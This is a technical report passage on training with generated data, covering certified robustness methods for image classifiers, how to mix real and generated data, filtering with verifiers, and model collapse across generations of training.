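Adding generated images to the training set raises certified accuracy on real photographs. Sehwag and colleagues trained smoothed classifiers for CIFAR-10 with a loss that penalises differences between a network's outputs on an image and on its noisy copy. At a radius of 110/255 (0.43), certified accuracy was 58.6% with real photographs alone and 66.2% with 10 million DDPM images added. Accuracy on unaltered photographs also rose, from 77.9% to 80.4%. Adding 500,000 real images instead gave a certified accuracy of 63.8%, a smaller gain but from one-twentieth as many images.

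These figures are not comparable with the robust accuracies above 70% in the previous section. A radius of 0.43 covers changes of about 2/255 in every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image, while the attacks in that section could change every value by up to 8/255. A Euclidean ball containing all such changes would need a radius of about 1.74, and smoothing certifies few images at that radius.

Other certificates need no noise. A network is 1-Lipschitz if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than that distance. A developer can build one by making every layer 1-Lipschitz. If the highest class score leads the second by a margin m, changing the image by a distance ε moves the list of scores by at most ε, which shrinks the lead by at most √2·ε. The label therefore can't change within a radius of m/√2. A margin of 0.20 is enough for the usual radius of 36/255, or about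 0.14. The certificate takes one pass through the network and is deterministic, so it can't fail through unlucky noise. It is computed from the network's weights and the image, so, as with smoothing, its validity doesn't depend on where the training data came from.

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, trained four such architectures on CIFAR-10 photographs and up to 10 million images from a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Their best certified accuracy on real test images was 69.05% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, 3.95 points above the previous best. For changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value, it was 41.78%, a gain of 1.39 points. The second gain is small, since they warn that a different random seed or learning-rate schedule can change certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point.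 In the two architectures where they varied the mix of real and generated images, training on generated images alone gave higher certified accuracy than training on real images alone.

The gain was largest for networks that had overfitted the real data. Altstidl and colleagues measured each network's generalisation gap, the difference between its accuracy on training images and on test images, after training without generated data. One architecture, SortNet, shows the pattern clearly:

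| SortNet, 3,000 epochs | Generalisation gap | Certified accuracy, real data only | Best certified accuracy with generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 4.16 points | 39.72% | 41.32% |
| Without dropout | 12.89 points | 37.44% | 41.71% |

Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. It helped when real images were scarce but slightly hurt performance once generated images were also preventing overfitting. Across all four architectures, the gain rose with the gap at a similar rate but from a different starting level. A developer can therefore use the gap to guess which version of a familiar architecture will benefit most, but predicting the size of the gain for a new architecture takes at least one trial with generated data. Both accuracies in the gap come from real images, so a developer with only generated images can't compute it.

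Training on generated data can add certificates for wrong predictions as well as correct ones. With SortNet, it enlarged the certified radii of both correctly and incorrectly classified test images. With LOT, the best Euclidean network, the radii stayed similar but more images were classified correctly. Altstidl and colleagues could distinguish these two effects only because they had labels for the real test images.

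### Diminishing returns

The largest LOT network reached a certified accuracy of 68.93% with 1 million generated images, 69.05% with 5 million and 69.03% with 10 million. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found a similar levelling off. When they trained on subsets of the real CIFAR-10 images, each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy. The trend continued as they moved on to generated images, using up to 1 million, but the gains eventually shrank for 1-Lipschitz networks of a fixed size. They suggest that the lower quality of generated images may partly explain this. Smoothed classifiers kept improving, but their scores are estimates from 1,000 noisy copies without the correction that a certificate requires.

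Careful design of the whole training procedure can increase the gains. Prach and Lampert cite a 1-Lipschitz network trained with 1 million generated images that reached a certified accuracy of 78.1% at radius 36/255. A model trained on 940 million images filtered the generated images, so this result draws on far more real data than CIFAR-10 contains.

Prach and Lampert also prove that robust learning can need vastly more data than ordinary learning. In their construction, each input has many coordinates equal to +1 or −1 and one very small coordinate. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of the large coordinates, and the sign of the small coordinate equals that label. A classifier that uses the small coordinate is always right, but an attacker can set that coordinate to zero with a tiny change. A robust classifier has to predict the label from the large coordinates, and each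 training example gives the label for only one combination.

With 50,000 training examples, the construction has 22 large coordinates and about 4.2 million combinations. The examples determine the label of at most 1.2% of these, and any learner can only guess the rest. A learner's robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is therefore at most 50.6%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

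The theorem applies to every learning method, including one that first fits a generator to the 50,000 examples and then trains a classifier on millions of the generator's outputs. A generator can't supply labels that neither its training data nor its design contains. Generated images could still help with photographs, which have much more structure than an arbitrary rule. But CIFAR-10, like the construction, contains faint patterns that are useful for accuracy and that an attacker can erase with small changes. When Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving 2% of the variation, an ordinary network still classified 85% of test images correctly.

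### Denoising the image before classifying it

Generative models can also help during classification. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combines two existing models into the base classifier, without retraining either. A diffusion model removes the noise that smoothing adds, and a standard classifier then labels the cleaned image. The diffusion model has already learned to predict clean images from noisy ones at many noise levels, so the only setting to choose is the step of its schedule that matches σ.

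The certificate carries over unchanged because the theorem holds for any base classifier, including one that denoises an image before classifying it. If the diffusion model makes mistakes, p falls and fewer photographs can be certified, but the remaining certificates are still valid. On 1,000 ImageNet test images, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 71.1%, 14 percentage points higher than any earlier method. The classifier was trained on a larger dataset than ImageNet, which probably accounts for part of the improvement. At radius 3, which needs much more noise, certified accuracy was only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method.

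Carlini and colleagues attribute the weak results at high noise to the diffusion model, which may fill in details of some other object when little of the original image is visible. The classifier then labels that object instead. Running the model through all its usual steps made this worse, because each step adds fresh noise and fills in more detail. A single step gave blurry images that were more faithful to the original, and classifiers recognised them more often. A newer sampling method that adds no fresh noise did even better.

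The classifier in this arrangement learned from natural images but receives denoised ones, which is an input shift in the opposite direction from the rest of this report. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the shift out. If ε is the noise, before scaling by σ, and ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of it, then

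denoised image = x + σ(ε − ε̂).

A small relative error in the noise estimate can move the image a long way. The noise on a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 components and, before it is scaled by σ, a typical length of about 55. At σ = 0.5, an error of a tenth of that length moves the image by about 2.8. In a test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between original and denoised images grew steadily with σ.

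Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned classifiers on randomly noised and denoised images. This raised the certified accuracy of a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 from 55.7% to 63.8% at radius 0.5. Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tune on harder cases. They draw random noise for a training image, adjust it in the direction that makes the denoised image hardest to classify, and train the classifier to label that image correctly. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 42.8% with ordinary fine-tuning to 46.6% with their method. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, it rose from 68% to 74%, a difference of six images in a test of only 100.

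A diffusion model can also serve as the classifier. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) estimate how probable a noisy image is under the model for each class, based on how well the model reconstructs the image when given that class, and choose the most probable class. They first prove that such a classifier is Lipschitz, but the certified radii from that proof can't exceed 0.39 and averaged 0.156. Randomised smoothing gives much larger radii for a version of the classifier that accepts noisy images.

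The table gives certified accuracies on real CIFAR-10 test images at four radii.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, no denoiser | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned, extra data | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuning, as rerun by Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
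| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, no extra data | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | – |

Small differences between papers' results are not very informative here. The rerun, evaluated on a random sample of 500 test images, scores 7 points higher at radius 1.0 than Carlini and colleagues did, even though it uses a smaller classifier. The comparison between the third and fourth rows is more reliable because the same team ran both with the same architecture.

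### When a generator defines the allowed changes

The certificates so far cover changes in colour values up to a certain size. Fog changes a photograph by far more than 0.64 without changing the bird's species, and no simple formula describes every foggy version of a scene. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) uses a generative model to describe these versions.

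Their generator G learns from pairs of images, one clean and one changed. It takes a clean image x and a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, and produces a changed version of x. Different codes give different amounts or kinds of fog. The allowed changes to x are all the images that G produces from codes within a distance δ of a typical one:

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ },

where two further networks compute the centre μ(x) and the scale σ(x) for each image (this σ is unrelated to the smoothing noise). The task is to prove that the classifier gives every image in S(x) the correct label.

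The researchers join the generator to the classifier and treat the pair as one network whose input is the code. A verification program then looks for a code within the limit that leads to a wrong label. Searching every code exactly takes too much computation, so the program replaces each curved function in the network with a simpler region that contains it. If no wrong label is possible in this looser version, none is possible in the real network. If the program finds a wrong label in the looser version, it checks whether the real network also gives it. If not, the program tightens the approximation near that point and tries again.

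The proof covers only images that G can produce. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, and they suggest a partial remedy. When verification fails, the program returns the image that caused the failure, and a person can judge whether the classifier has misread a realistic foggy photograph or the generator has drawn something that isn't fog. This helps only when verification fails. If a generator ignored its code and always returned the clean image, verification would pass easily and there would be no image to inspect. A generator that produces only light fog has a milder form of the same fault.

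Ruling this out requires evidence that real changes lie in or near S(x). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states such a condition, taken from earlier work on conditional variational autoencoders, the type of generator used here. The condition is that, for a clean image and its real changed version, some code of length at most α gives a generator output within β of the real changed image. The earlier work proves that this holds with high probability if the generator's average loss over the real distribution of pairs is low enough.

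The condition leaves two gaps. The proof must cover codes at least as far out as α, and the real foggy photograph may still lie up to β outside S(x). Suppose a developer closes both gaps by verifying all codes up to α and proving that the label is stable within β of every generated image. If 90% of clean photographs pass and the condition holds for 98% of real pairs, the classifier labels at least 90 − 2 = 88% of the foggy photographs correctly. The 98% is a population guarantee about pairs like those the generator learned from, so it may not hold for fog in another valley or fog photographed through another lens. A certificate for a Euclidean ball does not depend on which pairs the generator learned from.

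Wu, Tagomori and colleagues tested changes in brightness, contrast, blur and scale on handwritten digits, and changes in brightness and fog on CIFAR-10. Classifiers trained to handle these shifts had significantly higher certified robustness to them than other classifiers. But CIFAR-10 does not contain the same scene with and without fog, so software presumably added the fog to the training pairs. A generator that reproduces this fog perfectly has learned the software's version of fog, so the proof would still need to be checked against photographs taken in real fog.

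Verification of this kind has since become a standard test problem. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a yearly contest for verification programs. One of its benchmarks joins a generator to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the programs must prove that the classifier classifies each digit correctly at every slant the generator can produce from a ball of codes.

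## Choosing how much generated data to mix with real data

Adding generated images to the training set raised robust and certified accuracy on real photographs, but the gains levelled off, and images from a weaker generator lowered robust accuracy. A developer who has some real data and a generator therefore has to decide how much weight to give each source. We assume for now that the generator stays fixed and training happens once, since repeated rounds of generating and retraining bring further problems.

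### Less variance, more bias

Suppose the conservation group wants to estimate the mean of some quantity in field photographs, such as brightness on a standardised scale. It has 100 real measurements with a variance of 1, and unlimited generated ones whose mean is off by 0.05. The average of the real measurements has no bias but a variance of 1/100 = 0.01. The average of the generated ones has no variance but a squared bias of 0.05² = 0.0025. If the group gives weight w to the generated average and 1 − w to the real one, its expected squared error is

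(1 − w)² × 0.01 + w² × 0.0025.

The error is lowest at w = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.8, where it is 0.0020. The group would need 500 real measurements to do as well without the generator. If the generated mean is off by 0.3, the second coefficient rises from 0.0025 to 0.09 and the best weight falls to 0.1. The error is then 0.0090, which the group could match with 111 real measurements alone.

| Weight on generated data | Error if the offset is 0.05 | Error if the offset is 0.3 |
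|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.1 | 0.0081 | 0.0090 |
| 0.2 | 0.0065 | 0.0100 |
| 0.5 | 0.0031 | 0.0250 |
| 0.8 | 0.0020 | 0.0580 |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0900 |

With n real points of variance σ² and generated data offset by b, the best weight on the generated data is 1 / (1 + nb²/σ²), which falls as n grows. For σ² = 1, b = 0.05 and 10,000 real points, it is about 4%. Keeping the weight at 0.8 would leave a mean squared error of at least 0.8² × 0.0025 = 0.0016 however many real points were added, and 625 real points alone could achieve that error.

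The group needs to know the offset to choose the weight, and estimating the offset requires real data. With 100 real points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.1. The group would usually notice an offset of 0.3, but it couldn't tell an offset of 0.05 from no offset.

### A bound with a best ratio

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, extend this trade-off to general models. They analyse a model that minimises the mixed loss

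(1 − λ) × (average loss on N real examples) + λ × (expected loss under Q).

The second part is an expected loss, so the supply of generated data is again unlimited. The ratio λ/(1 − λ) is roughly the number of generated examples per real one. Under a standard bound for a pooled, finite sample, the best choice was either no generated data or as much as possible, which didn't match what happens in practice.

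Their proof uses algorithmic stability. If replacing one training example barely changes a model's losses, the model can't have fitted the peculiarities of that example, so its loss on new data should be close to its training loss. A larger λ makes training more stable because each real example has less influence. Up to constant factors, the expected loss on real data is at most

R* + λξW₂ + (1 − λ)S, where S = ( k₁R*/λ + k₂/(λN) + k₃W₂ )^(2/(d+2)).

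R* is the lowest real loss any model in the class achieves. W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance between P and Q that averages squared distances, and ξ converts it into a loss. The number d is the intrinsic dimension of the real data, roughly the number of independent ways the data vary, and the k's are constants.

The term λξW₂ is the bias from generated data and grows with λ. The last term is the error from instability and shrinks as λ grows. If the two distributions are identical, W₂ is 0 and the best λ is 1, so the developer should generate as much as possible. As W₂ grows, a large λ adds more bias, so the best λ falls. The theorem requires a smooth, strongly convex loss, Lipschitz models, enough real examples, and small values of R* and W₂. It explains why a best ratio exists, but can't be used to calculate that ratio in practice because its constants are unknown.

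For kernel regression, a method of fitting smooth functions, Shidani and colleagues derive a more explicit rule. The best ratio of generated to real examples rises with the noise in the real labels and falls as the generator's error grows. It is also roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of N, the number of real examples, so it halves when there is sixteen times as much real data.

One test of the theory used brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. The researchers trained a network to outline lesions, using 100 real scans and between 0.25 and 8 generated slices for each real slice. More real data always lowered the validation loss. Adding generated data lowered it at first and then raised it, with the best result at about two generated slices per real one. To make the generated slices worse, the researchers stopped the diffusion model before it had removed all the noise.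 With these slices, the best ratio was lower, and the loss rose more sharply beyond it.

The diffusion model had learned from the organisation's other scans, so its slices contained information from real patients that the lesion network had never received. A hospital may gain less if its generator learns from only the same 100 scans.

Their formula predicted a best ratio of 1.96, close to the observed 2, when they measured variance on the original colour scale. After they rescaled the data to unit variance, it predicted 0.12. Because the prediction depends so much on the units, the close match is weak support for the formula. A developer is safer training with several ratios and comparing the results on held-out real data. Their own comparison of eight ratios took about 222 GPU-hours.

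The best ratio also varies between tasks. *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) tested thirty ratios and found the lowest counting error at seven generated images per real one, only 7.6% lower than with real images alone. The error was almost constant between ratios of 7 and 18, and beyond about 22 the generated images increased it.

Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, compared two generated versions of CIFAR-10. When the generated images came from an early version of Stable Diffusion, 30–40% of the training set had to be real for classifiers to do about as well as those trained only on real images. Images from a generator closer to the real data needed little correction from real images.

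Real images also need to be spread across the classes. The early generator was worst at frogs, so Paxton and colleagues replaced only its frog images with real ones. The classifiers then recognised far more real frogs but also labelled many other animals as frogs, and average performance over all classes fell slightly. Frogs were the only class with real training images, so the classifiers had probably learned to treat any real-looking picture as a frog.

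### When a fixed share stops progress

In the brightness example, a fixed weight on generated data left an error that no amount of real data could remove. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, prove a similar result for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d features. Real and generated inputs have the same distribution, but their labels follow two different linear rules, with noise of variance σ². Let c² be the average squared difference between the two rules' answers. A fixed share p of the n training examples is generated, and least squares fits one rule to all of them. If the features are independent and equally variable, and d and n are large with n > d, the error on real data is approximately

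(σ² + p(1 − p)c²) × d/(n − d) + p²c².

The first term vanishes as n grows, but the second doesn't depend on n. With unlimited data, least squares converges to a weighted average of the two rules, a fraction p of the way from the real rule to the generated one. The error therefore levels off at p²c², and Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse.

They warn that even 1% of generated data can cause collapse. "Collapse" here means that the error stops falling, possibly at a very low level, since the floor at 1% is c²/10,000. If σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 features, the floor matters little until the training set reaches about a million examples.

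The result assumes that the share p stays fixed as the dataset grows, that c² stays above zero, and that a single rule must fit both kinds of label. The third assumption holds because real and generated inputs look alike, so the model can't apply a different rule to each. If the generator kept improving, or its share shrank towards zero, the floor would disappear. Giving generated examples less weight removes the floor only if that weight also shrinks to zero, because a fixed weight acts like a fixed share.

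Experiments with small networks on handwritten digits showed the predicted plateau. In an experiment that trained GPT-2, a small language model, on children's stories, generated stories slowed the improvement from more data. Dohmatob and colleagues expect a plateau there too, but the slowdown alone doesn't establish one.

The order of training also matters. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, study the same kind of problem with a model that takes one small step per example. If real and generated examples arrive in random order, the generated ones keep biasing the model towards the wrong rule, and the error floor remains. If all the generated examples come first, the later real ones gradually remove the bias, and the error can fall to zero. This beats training on the real examples alone only if the generated stage gives the model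 a starting point from which the real examples bring it closer to the real rule, because the steps on real data are the same in both cases.

### Why adding generated data can still help

Under the regression formula, adding generated data can reduce error, but it can also create a floor below which error can't fall. For example, a developer might have 100 features, with σ² = 1 and c² = 0.1, and add one generated example for every real one.

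| Real examples | Error with real data alone | Error with generated data added |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.000 | 0.367 |
| 1,000 | 0.111 | 0.079 |
| 2,100 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.026 |

With fewer than 2,100 real examples, adding generated ones reduces variance more than it increases bias. Above that number, the generated examples make the model less accurate, and the error approaches its floor of 0.025. The upper rows of the table apply to a developer with few real examples for the size of the model, as in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues. Strong model collapse concerns the bottom rows.

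Large experiments with language models also show gains from mixing. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. They mixed ordinary web text with web text that a language model had rephrased. With one third rephrased text and a large data budget, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text alone.

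The type of generated text made a large difference. Kang and colleagues also had a model write textbook-style chapters from keywords. A mixture with one third of this text beat web text after about 20 billion tokens (word fragments), but one with two thirds did worse. They found no sign of collapse with rephrased text at the scales they studied, while mixtures with textbook-style text showed patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. One likely reason is that rephrasing preserves much of what people wrote, which keeps the bias small.

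The web text in these experiments also differed from the test texts, which came from other collections. In the regression theorem, the real training data come from exactly the test distribution, so only generated data add bias. When the real data are biased too, cleaner generated text may bring the mixture closer to the test distribution. Similarly, Shidani and colleagues trained on real scans from a different organisation than the test scans. Adding generated slices modelled on the test organisation's scans improved results substantially, but when those slices were noisy, adding more real scans from the other organisation could work better.

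Generated text can also help because real text runs out. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), repeating real text has diminishing returns, and generated text adds signal. The best generated share was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion, though 25% was the largest share tried for the bigger model, so its optimum may be higher. But Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated a high generated share less well, so a developer can't yet infer the right share from model size.

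### Filtering with a verifier

A developer can also reduce the bias by discarding bad examples before training. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analyse a verifier, which may be a program, a person or another model, that decides which generated examples to keep. In their theory there are two classes, the inputs come from the real distribution, and a generator supplies labels that are wrong with probability p. The verifier keeps a share s of the correct labels and a share t of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, the trained classifier matches the best possible one if

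p × t < (1 − p) × s,

which means that correct labels must outnumber wrong ones among the examples kept. If wrong labels are in the majority, the classifier learns the reverse of the truth.

Suppose 70% of the generated labels are wrong, and the verifier keeps 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The kept examples with correct labels make up 27% of the generated set, and those with wrong labels make up 21%. The condition holds, even though 44% of the kept labels are wrong. With this verifier, it would hold for a generator that is wrong up to 75% of the time, compared with 50% without filtering.

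The theorem applies to an idealised case with a simple data distribution and a linear classifier. Having mostly correct labels overall isn't enough if the surviving mistakes follow a pattern the classifier can learn, as in the earlier example of perfect images with one wrong label in ten.

Feng and colleagues tested verification on a harder task, in which a network computes the eigenvalues of a matrix (numbers that describe how it stretches space). The generator's first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20% of matrices. At least one of its top 50 answers was that accurate for 60% of matrices, but the generator's confidence scores weren't enough to pick it out. A new network trained on 10 million unverified answers did worse than the generator. Using a perfect verifier to select the training answers nearly doubled accuracy.

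A much weaker verifier, which kept every correct answer and about half of the wrong ones, was also good enough for the new network to match the generator. About two thirds of the answers it kept must still have been wrong, so the two-class condition doesn't apply exactly here. This is probably because eigenvalues can be wrong in many different directions, whereas every wrong label in a two-class problem favours the same alternative.

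A stronger model isn't necessarily a better verifier. Feng and colleagues had the language model Llama-2 write news summaries and compared ways of selecting which ones to train on. Selection by a fine-tuned Llama-3 worked about as well as choosing at random, even though that model wrote better summaries itself. Training on the summaries Llama-2 selected from its own output produced a model better than the original generator. A verifier has to separate the generator's good outputs from its bad ones, and skill at the task doesn't guarantee that. The developer can estimate s and t on a small sample with trusted labels before paying for training.

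Llama-2's success also depended on new inputs. It had learned from an eighth of the training articles but summarised all of them, so the selected examples included real articles it hadn't trained on. When a generator also produces the inputs, filtering can't add cases that the generator never makes. Generator B made no night images, so filtering its outputs can't supply any. Odunlami and colleagues show that training then leaves the classifier unconstrained on that part of the real distribution.

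Filtering can make coverage worse. Generator A's images were 80% daylight, 15% dusk and 5% night. Suppose a cautious verifier keeps 90% of the daylight images, 60% of the dusk and 20% of the night. Night images then make up only 1.2% of what remains, and their density ratio rises from 4 to about 16, even if every surviving label is correct. Adding real photographs limits this. If 10% of the training distribution is real, no photograph can be more than ten times as likely in the field as in the mixture, whatever the generator or the verifier leaves out.

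## Training on model outputs over several generations

So far the generator learned from real data, and the developer trained on its outputs once. Suppose instead that the conservation group's first generator, generation 0, learns from real photographs, and that each later generator learns from images its predecessors made. If Qₜ is the distribution that generation t produces, total variation distances add up along the chain, and for any classifier h

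err_P(h) ≤ err_Qₜ(h) + TV(P, Q₀) + TV(Q₀, Q₁) + … + TV(Qₜ₋₁, Qₜ).

If the first distance is 0.10 and every later step adds 0.02, the guarantee has to allow 10 extra percentage points of error for generation 0 and 30 for generation 10. The true error may rise less, because changes from one generation to the next can partly cancel. The guarantee stays useful over many generations only if the steps shrink fast enough to keep their sum small, which depends on what data each generation learns from.

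### How rare events disappear

Suppose a species appears in 0.1% of field photographs, and generation 0 learns from 1,000 of them. The probability that none shows the species is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If none does, a model that reproduces the frequencies it observed gives the species probability zero. Later generations that learn only from this model's outputs cannot recover the species.

A species that survives the first round can still disappear in the next. If it appears k times in one set of 1,000 images, the next set will miss it with probability about e^(−k), which is 37% for one appearance, 5% for three and 0.7% for five. The count can rise or fall from round to round, but once it reaches zero the species cannot return. The chance that the species has disappeared is 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training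 from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) also aims to predict the loss of rare parts of a distribution from a single generation.

This loss doesn't show up in the average over many independent chains. The species' mean frequency stays at 0.1% because it appears in about 0.6% of the images in the few chains that still have it after ten rounds.

One missing species adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate. But suppose 200 such species together make up 20% of the photographs. On average, the missing species account for 7% of photographs after one round and 17% after ten. These are values of m, the uncovered share in the bound for partial coverage, so the ceiling on real error rises by about ten points between the first round and the tenth. A test set from the last generation contains none of the missing species, so it can't reveal the problem. A claim about one of those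 species, such as "at most 5% of its photographs get the wrong name", has no evidence behind it.

Common outcomes can also disappear over enough generations. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), a language model trained in each generation only on the previous generation's output ends with all its probability on a single outcome, and each outcome's chance of being the one that remains is its original probability. With two equally common outcomes and 1,000 samples per generation, one of them disappears after about 1,400 generations on average. Over a few generations, the main concern is losing rare outcomes.

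Sampling settings can speed up the loss. Developers often sample text at a temperature below 1, which favours likelier words. If a word has a 1% chance and its only alternative has a 99% chance, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 makes the rarer word appear about once in 4.5 million draws.

These calculations describe a model that copies observed frequencies. A neural network can sometimes produce a combination absent from its training data, such as a bird species from the data in new lighting, but it is unlikely to depict a species correctly if the data contains no examples of it.

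### The first studies of collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "model collapse" for the decline of such chains. The 2023 version of the study covered chains of three kinds of model: mixtures of normal distributions, variational autoencoders and language models. According to *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), every generation had the same number of training examples, all from the previous model.

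*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) summarises a result of Shumailov and colleagues about a normal distribution that is refitted each round to samples from the previous fit. The fitted mean can end up arbitrarily far from the true mean, while the fitted variance shrinks towards zero. The paper also covers a simpler version, in which the variance stays at 1 and each round estimates only the mean from n samples. Every round adds an independent error with variance 1/n, so after t rounds the error has variance t/n. With 100 samples per round, the typical error after 100 rounds is as large as the spread of the original data.

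Larger samples can keep such a chain stable without further real data. If the sample doubles every round, the total error variance never exceeds twice that of the first round. But after twenty doublings, the sample is about a million times its original size. Xu and colleagues prove for a broad class of models that sample sizes must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds, and faster still if the fitting method has a substantial bias.

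They also study how often a later model is better than the first by luck. In the simple example with equal sample sizes, the second estimate of the mean is closer to the truth than the first in about 35% of chains. An improvement in one generation is therefore weak evidence that a chain is stable.

Xie and Hu list two sources of error besides finite samples: models too limited to represent the distribution, and training that fails to find the best fit. More generated data does not remove either.

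### Replacement, accumulation and fresh data

A developer can build the training set for each generation in three ways:

- Replacement discards everything except the latest model's outputs.
- Accumulation keeps the original real data and adds each new batch of outputs.
- Fresh data means that new real examples arrive in every round, alongside the generated ones.

In the species example, accumulation keeps every real photograph from the first round, so any species in those 1,000 photographs stays in the training set. A species missing from them can return only if later rounds include fresh data. If 100 of the 1,000 examples in each round are new photographs, the species has a 9.5% chance of appearing in any given round.

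Gerstgrasser and colleagues compare replacement with accumulation in linear regression. Each model fits labels with noise of variance σ², and then labels the next batch of T examples, with new noise of the same size. With d independent, equally variable features, the error on real data of the n-th model in the chain is

- replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n
- accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

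Under replacement, the noise from each round enters the squared error at full weight. Under accumulation, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the training set when it arrives, so its noise has a weight of 1/i². These weights sum to less than π²/6, or about 1.64, for any number of rounds.

The larger training set explains only part of the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider replacing the old data with an equally large set generated entirely by the latest model. The weights are then 1/i, and their sum grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the three errors for 100 features, noise variance 1 and 1,101 examples per batch.

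| Model in the chain | Replacement | Replacement with a growing set | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10th | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 100th | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

The theorem covers errors in the labels only. Its inputs are the same real ones in every round, so no rare input can disappear.

Their experiments do generate whole examples, using chains of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size. With replacement, the loss on held-out stories rose from generation to generation for every model, and faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. With accumulation, the loss stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment measures fidelity to a "real" distribution that was itself model-written, not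 to stories written by people.

The results for images are less reassuring. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on CelebA, a set of 200,000 face photographs. With replacement, the generated faces eventually all looked alike. With accumulation, the test error still rose, but much more slowly. The models kept the main differences between faces, such as gender, but apparently stopped producing glasses and accessories. A developer who watched only the average error could easily have missed this loss. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a different architecture, trained on a much smaller dataset, got worse quickly despite accumulation.

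*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation avoids collapse in maximum likelihood estimation only under regularity conditions. Such conditions typically require the fitted model to change smoothly with the data. According to Amin and colleagues, Barzilai and Shamir's main guarantee also requires sample sizes that grow with the number of rounds. The π²/6 limit for linear regression therefore does not necessarily hold for other models.

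### When generated data outnumber real data

Amin and colleagues combine accumulation with fresh data. In each round, a share α of the new examples comes from the previous model and the rest are real, but the learner can't tell which is which. They first study estimating a mean by averaging all the data collected so far.

Let eₜ be the error of the estimate after t rounds. The generated examples in a new batch centre on the previous estimate, so the batch inherits a share α of the previous error and adds noise uₜ of its own. The new estimate gives weight (t − 1)/t to the old average and 1/t to the new batch, hence

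eₜ = ((t − 1 + α)/t) × eₜ₋₁ + uₜ/t.

If V is the variance of the noise in one round, the variance of the error follows

Var(eₜ) = ((t − 1 + α)/t)² × Var(eₜ₋₁) + V/t².

With α = 0, this gives V/t, the usual rate for real data. With α = 1, the old error never shrinks and the noise terms add up to π²/6 times V, as in the regression. For α between 0 and 1, averaging reduces the effect of new noise like 1/t, while early errors fade like 1/t^(2(1 − α)) as real examples dilute them. The slower of these rates determines how fast the variance falls, which is like 1/t when α is below ½ and like 1/t^(2(1 − α)) when α is above ½. Amin and colleagues include α = ½ in the 1/t range, but their recursion gives (log t)/t there, which is slightly slower.

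The table gives the variance as a multiple of V.

| Generated share α | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.056 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

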